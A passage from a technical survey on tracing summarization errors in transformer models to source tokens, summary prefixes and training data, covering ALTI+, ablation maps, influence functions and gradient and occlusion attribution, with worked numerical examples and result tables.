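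Suppose three words contribute the vectors (5, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1), which add up to an output of (4, 2). The output has a Manhattan length of 6, and the vectors' Manhattan distances from it are 2, 3 and 9. Subtracting these distances from 6 gives 4, 3 and −3. The formula replaces the negative number with zero, so the shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. The third word had a considerable effect, since the output would have been (6, 3) without it, but the method gives it no credit because its vector points in the opposite direction from the output.

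Ferrando and her or his colleagues' choice of distance over length has two motives.

A vector's length ignores its direction, and Euclidean length also gives too much influence to the few dimensions in which transformers hold unusually large values. In a deletion test on film reviews, removing the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence in its label by 0.308 on average, compared with 0.214 for the best gradient method and 0.090 for rollout. This is good evidence that ALTI works on an encoder that classifies text, but the evidence is weaker for models that generate text.

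Multiplying the matrices of shares from all the encoder layers gives $C^{\text{enc}}$, which records how much each source word contributes to each encoder output. It plays the same role as the table of shares for "Kent" and "library".

The decoder needs one more step, because its cross-attention block adds the encoded source to a residual vector that comes from the prefix. ALTI+ treats the residual as one more input and calculates its share along with those of the encoder outputs. It then divides the residual's share among the prefix positions, according to their contributions in the decoder's self-attention. If $S^{(\ell)}$ holds the shares of the encoder outputs in decoder layer $\ell$ and $P^{(\ell)}$ those of the prefix positions, the source contributions build up like this:

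$$R^{(\ell)} = P^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)} + S^{(\ell)} C^{\text{enc}}$$

The first term accounts for the source material that the vectors at the prefix positions already contain from lower layers. In a decoder with two layers, each taking 30% from the source, the source's total share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the prefix's share is 0.49.

ALTI+ gives each output token one set of scores covering both the source and the prefix. Earlier work on translation used layer-wise relevance propagation to separate the contributions of source and prefix, but reported only averages over a dataset. For "blaze", ALTI+ might attribute most of the prediction to "Firefighters" in the prefix. The scores for "Firefighters" would then show the link to the article.

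### Why estimates of the mixing differ

With this method, Ferrando and colleagues found much less mixing than Brunner's group had. In a six-layer German-to-English model, an average of 41% of a source token's final encoder vector came from the token itself. In a multilingual model with twelve encoder layers, the average was 47%.

Neither paper compares the two measures on the same model, so we can only infer the reasons for the gap from the methods. The models may account for part of it. BERT is trained to fill in blanks from context, whereas a translation encoder has to pass on each word in a form the decoder can translate. The calculations differ too. Gradients give every token a positive score, and dozens of very small scores add up, while ALTI sets the weakest contributions to zero, which raises the shares of the rest. Gradients measure sensitivity to a change and, as Kobayashi and colleagues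 observed in 2020, do not account for the size of the input. They also pass through the feed-forward networks, which ALTI skips.

Although the estimates disagree, the conclusion for someone reading a heat map is the same, because on either one most of what the decoder collects from a typical position comes from other words. With a cross-attention weight of 0.9, a word that keeps 10.7% of its vector gets about a tenth of the credit through its own position, and one that keeps 41% gets a little over a third. Both may get more through other positions.

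### What the calculation leaves out

Feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT-2. They process each position separately, but the vector they receive there is already a mixture of words, and they can change its proportions. Their output is also hard to split into contributions from each word. For example, if two words contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is 1, but the outputs for each word alone are 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

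Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* by using integrated gradients, which divide an output exactly among its inputs by adding up gradients along a path from zero. They compared contribution maps before and after each feed-forward network. On a scale where 0 means that the ranking stayed the same, the average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, with much larger changes in some layers. The residual connections and normalization around the networks partly cancelled their effect. Leaving the networks out therefore probably distorts the scores moderately, though the experiment included no encoder-decoder models.

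ALTI+ also leaves out the softmax, which is a more serious problem for diagnosing errors. It measures what went into the decoder's final vector, but not how the model converts that vector into probabilities. Its scores would be the same whether we wanted to explain "blaze" or "flood" as the next word, so they cannot explain why the model gave one a higher probability than the other. Gradient methods avoid this limitation because they start from the probability of a particular token.

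Multiplying the matrices also assumes that each layer uses everything in a vector in the same proportions. If a vector is half "flood" and half "Firefighters", the next layer might use only the half from "flood", but the product would still divide the credit equally. Abnar and Zuidema warned about simplifying assumptions of this kind in rollout, and ALTI+ also relies on this one.

### Attention to the end of the sentence

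Vector lengths explain why many heat maps show heavy weight on punctuation and on the token that marks the end of the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-to-English model five times. Each time, the model learned to shrink the value vector of one closing token almost to zero. This was the end-of-sentence token in four runs and the final full stop in the fifth.

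A cross-attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head cannot ignore the source outright, but it can put its weight on a vector that is nearly empty. Cross-attention then adds very little, and the residual connection carries the prefix forward almost unchanged. ALTI+ supports this account, since in nearly every decoder layer the residual's share rose with the weight on the end-of-sentence token.

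The pattern also depends on the word being written. When the model writes a preposition or similar word, it puts more than half its attention on the closing tokens 49.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% for numerals. A preposition often follows from the words before it, as "for" does after "thanking", while a number usually has to come from the source. Heavy attention to the end of the source is therefore a useful sign that the model was relying on the prefix. Cao and Wang found that BART's lower layers often favour the first token of the document, which looks similar, but attention weights alone cannot establish that this token has the same function.

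An attention head's value vectors usually have 64 dimensions. Brunner and colleagues proved that for such a head, if a text has more than 65 tokens, as nearly any news article does, infinitely many sets of valid weights generally produce exactly the same output. Their proof concerns self-attention, but it relies only on the form of the weighted sum, which is the same in cross-attention. When they removed the part of BERT's attention that had no effect on the output, the large peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

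### Comparing the scores with human word alignments

Translation researchers often test such methods against word alignments, in which people match source words to their translations. The alignment error rate measures disagreement with these matches, and zero is a perfect score. The figures below are for a German-to-English test set of 508 sentence pairs, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Alignment error rate |
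|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 47.7 |
| Weights combined with vector lengths | 41.4 |
| The same, with residual connection and normalization | 42.5 |
| Raw weights, ignoring the closing tokens | 39.3 |
| ALTI+ contributions | 38.8 |

ALTI+ has the lowest error in the table, but its lead over simply ignoring the closing tokens is only half a point, less than the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement over raw weights seems to come from discounting tokens that contribute nothing. The 38.8 also covers only the cross-attention step. It is calculated by scoring the contributions of encoder outputs and matching each output to the word in the same position, so it does not test the tracing back through the encoder.

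A low error rate would not prove that an alignment reflects how the model works. GIZA++, a statistical program that aligns words without looking inside the translation model, has an error rate of 21.0. The error for raw attention weights falls to 29.8 if we read them one step later, when the translated word has become the decoder's input. But by then the model has already chosen the word, so the weights cannot explain the choice.

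An accurate explanation can raise the error rate. Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe a case where the model relied heavily on the prefix, especially the word "ladies", to predict "gentlemen". An alignment test accepts only German words as answers, so it would count an explanation that correctly points to "ladies" as a mistake.

Summaries have no comparable answer key because many summary words have no single counterpart in the source. Annotators could link "Portugal" in the plane-crash summary to "Lisbon" in the article because "Lisbon" is evidence for it, but the model may have used something else to produce the word.

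### Larger models and longer texts

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins later applied ALTI to decoder-only models in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024). They gave models with 7 billion parameters five sample translations, followed by a new sentence to translate, and added up the contributions of each part of the prompt. In one case the new sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the first sample. The output was an exact copy of the first sample's translation, so here the scores pointed to the source of the error.

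Zaranis and colleagues also found that earlier samples generally contributed more than later ones, though this broader finding is harder to interpret. In models without special training on translations, the first sample contributed most in over 95% of cases. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout favours early tokens in a decoder, because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Position cannot be the whole explanation, because an instruction placed before the samples contributed very little. But contributions still tended to decline across the samples, and some of that decline may come from rollout.

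They also had to discard long prompts because the calculation needed too much memory. ALTI constructs a vector for every pair of positions in every layer, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. An average CNN article is about 1,000 tokens long, which with vectors of 1,024 numbers means about a billion numbers per layer. A program can save memory by processing a few positions at a time, but it still has to do all the arithmetic.

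## Summary words that come from training rather than the document

The methods covered so far divide the credit for a summary word among the tokens in the document and the summary prefix. For some words, this misses the real explanation, which lies in the training data. A decoder is also a language model, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, so it can often continue its own prefix without help from the document. In the library example, a score that credits the prefix for "blaze" would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why "Firefighters have tackled a" leads to that word.

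### Taking the document away

Xu and Durrett looked for such words by removing the document. They let BART write a summary as usual, then went back over it token by token. At each step, they gave four versions of BART the same prefix and compared their probabilities for the next token.

| Version | Model | Document |
|---|---|---|
| $LM_\emptyset$ | BART with pretraining only | none |
| $S_\emptyset$ | BART fine-tuned to summarize | none |
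| $S_{part}$ | BART fine-tuned to summarize | one or more parts |
| $S_{full}$ | BART fine-tuned to summarize | all of it |

They measured how far two versions disagree with the L1 distance, which adds up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary:

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 when the two versions give identical probabilities and 2 when they have no likely token in common. If the full summarizer gives a word a probability of 100% and another version gives it 75%, the distance is 0.5, because the probabilities differ by 0.25 for that word and by a total of 0.25 for the other words.

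In one example, a summary says that David Cameron urged Londoners to vote against Labour's Sadiq Khan. Without the article, the language model gave "Cameron" a probability of 1% after "David", while the full summarizer gave it 99%. Both gave "Khan" a probability of 99% after "Sadiq". But the summarizer needed the article to write "Sadiq", which had a probability of 97% with the article and 1% without it. Masking "Khan" in the article lowered the 97% to 38%. So the article's "Khan" helped produce the summary's "Sadiq", and "Sadiq" was then enough to produce "Khan". The invented "blaze" could have arisen in the same indirect way.

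### A map of the decisions

Xu and Durrett plotted every generated token by its distance from the two versions that had no document. On XSum, the tokens fell into these regions:

| Region | Distance between $LM_\emptyset$ and $S_{full}$ | Distance between $S_\emptyset$ and $S_{full}$ | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the document | over 0.5 | over 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Language-model-like | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 17.6% |
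| Pretraining | under 0.5 | over 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | over 1.5 | under 0.5 | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so lie between the regions. Xu and Durrett chose the boundaries by eye, but moving them a little would not change much because most points are in the corners or along the edges. Outside the first region, at least one version without the document always comes within 0.5 of the full summarizer. So for about 30% of tokens, a model that never saw the article would have made nearly the same prediction.

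Many of these tokens are harmless. Prepositions and determiners such as "the" make up half of the language-model-like region. Another 13.5% are nouns, including "Nations" after "United" and "Obama" after "Barack". The map includes both true and false words, so we can't use it to estimate how many errors come from training. It does show that summary words quite often have no source in the document.

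### Phrases from fine-tuning and pretraining

In the fine-tuning region, the summarizer predicts the word without seeing the article, but the original language model does not. The clearest example is a stock opening that the BBC uses for a regular column, "In our series of letters from African journalists". About 0.5% of XSum summaries, roughly a thousand, start this way. In XSum's training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 3% in CNN/DailyMail. Across word pairs in this region, the second word follows the first 16% of the time in XSum and 6% in CNN/DailyMail. BART learned the house style of its training data, including how the BBC writes sums of money.

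The pretraining region is harder to interpret. Here the original language model agrees with the full summarizer, but the fine-tuned model without a document does not. Xu and Durrett found more of these cases on CNN/DailyMail. In the summary "Danny Welbeck was named man of the match", the language model gave "match" a probability of 99%, whereas the fine-tuned model without the document gave "year" 99%. They suspected that BART had seen some of these articles and summaries during pretraining, because the language model's probabilities seemed too high for words that were hard to predict.

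Researchers checked for overlap between pretraining data and reference summaries by searching OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that developers have used for pretraining. They searched its CNN and Daily Mail pages from March to May 2015 and counted a match when a page shared more than three seven-word sequences with a reference summary. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test items in CNN/DailyMail (4.5%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation items. Over 90% of the matches contained large chunks of the reference summary. The true overlap is probably higher, because the search covered only two websites and three months.

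This is good evidence that test summaries were available for a model to memorize, but weaker evidence that memory produced the words in the pretraining region. The article about Welbeck also contained the phrase "man of the match", so the summarizer may have copied "match" from there. Since $S_\emptyset$ and $S_{full}$ are the same network, only the article can have changed the prediction from "year" to "match". The 2.5% is therefore better read as the share of words that the original language model would have guessed anyway than as the share that came from its memory.

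### Does the empty input give a fair test?

If a version of the model without the document makes the same prediction as the full model, Xu and Durrett treat the prefix as sufficient to explain the word, though perhaps not necessary. They accept that the full model could be doing something different internally, such as using "Khan" from the article to arrive at the same 99%. Ablation shows only that the article wasn't needed for the prediction.

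The ablated model may also behave strangely, because fine-tuning always paired a summary with an article and never trained the summarizer to write from an empty input. Xu and Durrett therefore fine-tuned another copy of BART on summaries alone. Its most probable token matched that of $S_\emptyset$ in 55% of cases, which they consider fairly high, but the figure is hard to judge. Neither model has the article, so we would expect their predictions to differ at the 70% of steps that depend on it. If the two models agreed at all the other steps, they would need to agree at only about a third of these to reach 55%. But they could also reach 55% while often disagreeing on language-model-like words, which are the ones that matter here. Xu and Durrett don't break the figure down by region.

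Their tests with part of the document are more reassuring. They gave the summarizer one sentence of the article at a time and recorded the highest probability it assigned to the summary word given any single sentence. This was at least 0.69 for three quarters of the words on XSum, and at least 0.95 for three quarters on CNN/DailyMail. The summarizer evidently handles inputs much shorter than those it trained on, but this may not hold when it is given no document at all.

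### Low uncertainty usually means copying

The ablation test needs several runs of the model. A cheaper clue is how certain the model is about each token, which Xu and colleagues measured with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as probability spreads over more tokens. They ignored the unlikely tokens that make up the last 5% of the probability and took 10,000 steps each from BART and PEGASUS on both news datasets. They then checked whether each pair of neighbouring words in the summary also appeared in the article.

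| | Median entropy, pair in the article | Median entropy, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| XSum | 1.20 | 1.75 |

An entropy of 0.95 is equivalent to a choice between about 2.6 equally likely tokens, and 2.27 to a choice between about 9.7. On CNN/DailyMail, entropy was high at the start of a sentence and fell quickly over the first fifth of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first selects a source sentence and then copies it. When entropy was low, the cross-attention weights also concentrated on source tokens that matched the previous word and the next one, as they would if the model were copying the article word by word. On XSum, the gap between the medians was much smaller and entropy stayed high for most of the sentence.

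Low entropy, however, does not reliably show that a particular word was copied from the article. The language model gave "Khan" a 99% probability without seeing the article, so a word can have low entropy without depending on the source. Finding the phrase in the article does not prove copying either. "Barack Obama" might appear in the article, and the summarizer might write "Obama" with almost no uncertainty, even though the article had no effect on the choice. Entropy and word overlap would both suggest copying, and only the ablation test would cast doubt on it.

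### Finding training examples with unsupported words

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) also compared a language model with a model that sees the source, but applied the comparison to the training examples instead of the output. The models were trained on WikiBio, where the task is to write the first sentence of a person's biography from a table of facts. An earlier analysis had found that 62% of the dataset's reference sentences contained information missing from the table. Filippova trained two models with the same architecture. $LM$ learned only from the sentences, while $LM_x$ also received the tables. Because $LM$ was trained without a source, the comparison avoids running a summarizer on an input it was not trained for.

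Suppose a table gives a woman's profession as writer but omits her nationality, and the reference begins "is a French writer". After "is a", $LM_x$ expects "writer", so it gives "French" a very low probability. $LM$ has no idea what comes next, so it leaves some probability for a nationality. The word "French" is therefore less surprising to the model without the source, which suggests that the source does not support it. The score for a training example is the share of such words:

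$$hal(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ p_{LM}(y_t) > p_{LM_x}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual word, $\hat{y}_t$ is the word to which $LM_x$ gave the highest probability, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Filippova divided the examples into five groups by this score, tagged each input with its group, and trained the model again. The model then generated sentences using the tag for the cleanest group. Human raters judged 66% of these sentences faithful, up from 51% for the same model without tags, and the sentences covered just as many facts from the tables. Scoring examples by word overlap instead raised the figure to 76%, but the sentences covered slightly fewer facts. Word overlap also penalizes reasonable inferences. For example, one reference called a man a footballer and manager, which a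 reader could work out from the clubs and dates in the table, and only the overlap method marked these words as unsupported.

The data and architecture stayed the same apart from the tags, so the improvement is good evidence that the model had learned to add unsupported details from its training examples. The experiment did not involve summarization, but XSum's reference summaries also contain unsupported details.

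### Names that override the article

Removing the document shows what a model would write with no evidence. Researchers can also test what it writes when the document contradicts associations it learned in training. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities. They replaced each person's name with one from another country and left everything else unchanged, including the stated nationality. If the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name, they counted it as a hallucination.

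In one biography, researchers replaced the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a former athlete from France who had won French titles. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, produced a summary in which Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

They also tested the models before fine-tuning by having them complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and checking how often the most probable country was correct. The table groups both results by the origin of the name.

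| Origin of the name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% | 15.7% |

The more strongly a pretrained model linked names to a country, the more often the summarizer invented that nationality. Across countries, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copied more from the source. Its copied fragments averaged 8.5 words, compared with 2.0 for BART.

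These Wikipedia pages were probably in the models' training data, so the errors might have come from memorized facts about the people rather than from their names. Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rates were 4% for German names and 2% for French ones, but 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese names. The pattern held, which suggests that the models had learned a general association between kinds of name and countries.

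Tracing an error like this to the input gives a correct but incomplete answer. The name "Naoki Tsukahara" triggered the error, so a good influence score should highlight it, but the name is not evidence that the man was born in Tokyo. The rest of the article also affects the error rate. BART got the nationality wrong more often when a European name appeared in a biography of someone from Asia or Africa (21%) than in one of someone from Europe or the Americas (6%).

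Fine-tuning changed how often the errors occurred but not which countries they affected. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* summaries, it made fewer errors, but the correlation with the pretrained associations rose above 0.9. They also tried adapters, which are small added layers trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. Adapters cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7% but lowered ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference, by about one point. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) similarly found less political bias in summaries when fewer parameters were tuned.

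These results suggest that the associations probably come from pretraining, but they are correlational, because Ladhak and colleagues did not change the pretraining and measure the effect. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced bias in models before fine-tuning and found that this did little to change how two classifiers behaved afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' behaviour better. A summarizer may differ, because it can write the association out as a false fact, but the classifier results give reason to doubt that fixing the pretrained model would fix the summaries.

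### Scoring the training examples

If an error comes from training, we might want to know which examples caused it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model, and see whether the error disappears, but repeating this for every example would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them from robust statistics to neural networks in 2017.

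Let $e$ be the article together with the faulty summary, and let $z$ be a training example. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a high loss means a low probability. Its gradient, $\nabla \ell$, lists how the loss would respond to a small increase in each parameter. The influence of $z$ on $e$ is

$$I(z, e) = \nabla \ell(e)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Without the matrix $H$, this is the dot product of two gradients, which many researchers use on its own and call gradient similarity. For example, if a model has two parameters and the gradient for the error is (2, 1), a training example with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3. The two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so a training step that makes this example more probable also makes the error more probable. An example with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 + 1 = −1, and training on it makes the error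 slightly less probable.

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse corrects for differences in how far parameters can move with little effect on the overall loss. For a small language model with 124 million parameters, $H$ would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. TracIn, a well-known method that leaves it out, adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate at that point.

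### Comparing the error with its correction

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested how well these scores find the causes of errors in summaries. They planted mistakes in the XSum training data. For example, when an article and its reference summary both mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary half the time. This altered 2,383 summaries, or 1.2% of the training data. They did the same with three other pairs of places, then fine-tuned BART and collected five of its summaries containing each planted error. A good method should rank the altered training examples above the rest.

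TracIn did badly, scoring 3.2 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scores 0.8. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share and uses no information from the model, scored 12.9.

Ladhak and colleagues argue that scoring the error alone is the wrong approach. Many training examples make a false summary more likely simply because they make any summary on that subject more likely. For the library article, nearly every training summary about firefighters would raise the probability of "Firefighters have tackled a blaze", but most would also help a correct sentence about firefighters pumping out a basement. So they correct the faulty summary by hand and subtract the influence on the correction, $c$, from the influence on the error:

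$$I_{contrast}(z) = I(z, e) - I(z, c)$$

Anything that helps both summaries equally cancels out. They also replaced the gradient formula with a more direct calculation. They trained two copies of the same model for a few steps, one on the corrected summaries and the other on the faulty ones, then measured the loss of every training example under both. An example is suspect if the corrected copy predicts it much worse than the faulty copy does. Finally, they trained a separate classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to recognize similar mistakes elsewhere in the data.

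The choice of comparison mattered far more than how influence was estimated. The complete method scored 93.2. For the London and Belfast pair, it scored 96.4, which fell to 86.5 without the classifier and to 17.7 without the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2.1 to 86.8.

Planted errors are easy to define, so Ladhak and colleagues also tried the method on real ones. BART, trained on summaries from the *New York Times*, often named people the article did not mention. The researchers corrected 20 such summaries, removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained BART.

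| How they chose the examples to remove | Number removed | Summaries with an unsupported name | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.1% | 44.5 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.9% | 41.2 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.8% | 43.7 |
| Contrastive method | 20,000 | 11.9% | 43.8 |
| Contrastive method | 50,000 | 5.2% | 42.5 |
| Automatic check for unsupported names | 23,000 | 7.1% | 44.9 |

The TracIn row shows that removing 50,000 examples does not by itself reduce the errors, so the contrastive method clearly found the right kind of example. But a plain filter that removed a similar number (last row) did better, and it also improved ROUGE-L. A rule is therefore the better choice when someone can write one for the error. Attribution is more useful when people can recognize a mistake but cannot describe it precisely enough for a program to find it.

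The method assumes that bad outputs come from bad training data. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may instead learn a misleading pattern from correct data, and that removing examples might not help in that case. The invented "blaze" could easily be such an error. Every training summary in which firefighters tackle a blaze may be true of its own article, so there would be no faulty examples to remove.

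### What recent tests of attribution have found

Most work since then has used decoder-only models, and tests of influence functions have given conflicting results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. Three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example as the most influential between 0.1% and 21% of the time. Comparing the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for each training example succeeded at least 96% of the time.

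That test assumes that the examples most like an answer caused it, which favours any method that looks for similarity. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) got a contrary result in *LoRIF* when they trained small models on random subsets of a dataset and measured how well each method predicted the changes in output. The correlation was 0.01 for comparing internal vectors and 0.34 for LoRIF, their own influence method. The two papers used different models and data, but together they suggest that the most convincing training example may not have affected the output.

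In a more controlled test, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026, *Under the Influence*) trained small models on Wikipedia, then trained them again without the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. The original model had learned roughly 660 of the facts for which Wikipedia contained enough evidence. The retrained model lost only 261 of these, so it could get most of them right without the sentences they seemed to come from.

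For the facts that did disappear, Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. Like Ladhak and colleagues, they compared the right answer with a wrong one. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With the most consistent method overall, about two thirds mentioned only one part, for example "Paris" without "France". Such sentences may have affected the model by teaching it that "Paris" is a common answer. Someone auditing a false summary should therefore not expect to find one training sentence that contains the false claim. The link between Japanese names and Japan is also unlikely to come from any one sentence.

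Repeated phrases are also hard to trace to individual training examples. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example, but about a thousand XSum summaries begin with the phrase about African journalists, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though together they account for the phrase. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that redundant examples make attribution less accurate. The true effect of removing one example is itself hard to measure, because training runs with different random starting values differ anyway. To check LoRIF against real removals, Li, Le and their co-authors had to repeat the training with 50 different starting values, on a task with only 1,024 examples. The average correlation was 0.40.

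The contrastive method also requires someone to write corrections. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It trains one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss changes. But without a correction, the method can't separate the false word from the rest of the sentence.

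The storage and computing time that gradient methods need have fallen quickly. These methods usually store a compressed gradient for every training example so they can process many queries later. For a model with 7 billion parameters, an earlier method needed 1,639 gibibytes of storage and took 13 minutes to process 1,000 queries. LoRIF needed 81 gibibytes and 36 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy. It also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. But it still has to compute a gradient for every example once, and none of the large tests covered pretraining data.

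Tracing a summarizer's errors to its fine-tuning data now takes a feasible amount of compute, since XSum is about as large as the smallest dataset in the main LoRIF tests. Tracing an error to the pretraining data is much harder, and for many models outsiders cannot try because they don't have the data. Xu and Durrett had to search OpenWebText because they could not verify exactly what data BART was pretrained on.

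## What gradient, relevance and occlusion scores can establish

About 70% of the tokens that BART generates on XSum depend on the article, and for these we can ask which part they depend on. Gradient, relevance and occlusion methods, unlike cross-attention weights and ALTI+ scores, estimate how much each source token affected the model's score for a particular word, such as "blaze".

### Four ways to score a source token

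Occlusion is the most direct method. We hide one source token, keep the summary prefix fixed, run the model again, and record how far the probability of the summary token falls:

$$s_i = P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - P(y_t \mid x_{\neg i}, y_{<t})$$

Here $x_{\neg i}$ is the document with token $i$ hidden. We have to choose how to hide the token, since we could delete it, replace it with a mask, or set its vector to zero. We can also hide whole sentences instead of single tokens.

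The input gradient estimates the effect without hiding anything. Backpropagation, the calculation behind neural network training, gives the response of the summary token's score to a tiny change in each number of each source vector. Multiplying this gradient by the vector gives

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. Some researchers use the length of the gradient instead, which measures sensitivity but cannot show whether the token made the word more or less likely.

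A tiny change reveals little when the model already has more evidence than it needs. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When $x$ is 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would drop to 0 if we took the input away. Integrated gradients get around this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

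$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial q(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the whole path is flat and the score is 0. Both scores are correct, because integrated gradients attribute the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines what the score explains. For text, the usual baselines are a sequence of mask tokens or vectors of zeros, neither of which resembles a document.

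Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. The relevance of each unit goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} z_i}{\sum_k w_{kj} z_k}\, R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. The negative share marks evidence against the word. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator. The rule covers only weighted sums, but attention multiplies two computed quantities together, so the user has to choose how to divide the relevance between them.

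The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The figures in the table are for a 1,000-token article and a 60-token summary, with 20 steps along the path for integrated gradients.

| Method | Work for one summary token | Work for the whole summary | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 backward pass | 60 backward passes | Length of the gradient, or product with the input |
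| Relevance propagation | 1 backward pass | 60 backward passes | Rules for each type of layer |
| Integrated gradients | 20 backward passes | 1,200 backward passes | Baseline, number of steps |
| Occlusion | 1,000 runs | 1,000 runs | What replaces a token, tokens or sentences |

A backward pass gives scores for one summary token at a time, while a single occlusion run gives new probabilities for all 60 tokens if we hold the summary fixed. Occlusion therefore takes more compute than a backward pass when we want to explain one word, but the two are comparable over a whole summary.

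### One map for every summary word

Explaining a classifier's output takes one list of scores per text, but explaining a summary takes a separate list for each of its tokens. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python library of the same name that computes these lists for encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. The 60-token summary in the table would produce a grid of 60,000 scores. Gradient methods get each score by reducing a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the large version of BART, to a single number, and the score depends on how they do this. For example, adding the numbers in the vector (3, −3) gives 0, while taking the vector's length gives about 4.2.

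Xu and Durrett recommend scoring only the source, not the summary prefix, because recent summary words always look relevant. Sarti and colleagues let users choose but think that including the prefix is usually better, since it often explains what the model generated next. For "blaze", leaving out the prefix would omit the phrase "Firefighters have tackled a", and the scores would still rank the source tokens even if none of them was responsible. Xu and Durrett avoid this problem by running their ablation test first and scoring only the words that need the article. Researchers who skip that test should include the prefix.

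Even a clear result can be hard to interpret, because a single score doesn't separate what made the model write a certain kind of word from what determined the word's form. In one of Sarti and colleagues' examples, a translation model with 418 million parameters translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and wrote "zijn" ("his") instead of "haar" ("her"). Among the English words, "her" still had the highest gradient score for "zijn", 0.21, while "teacher" had 0.03. Presumably "her" made the model write a possessive pronoun, and the gender came from somewhere else, perhaps from "leraar" (a male teacher) in the prefix, which scored 0.13.

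### Why this word rather than that one

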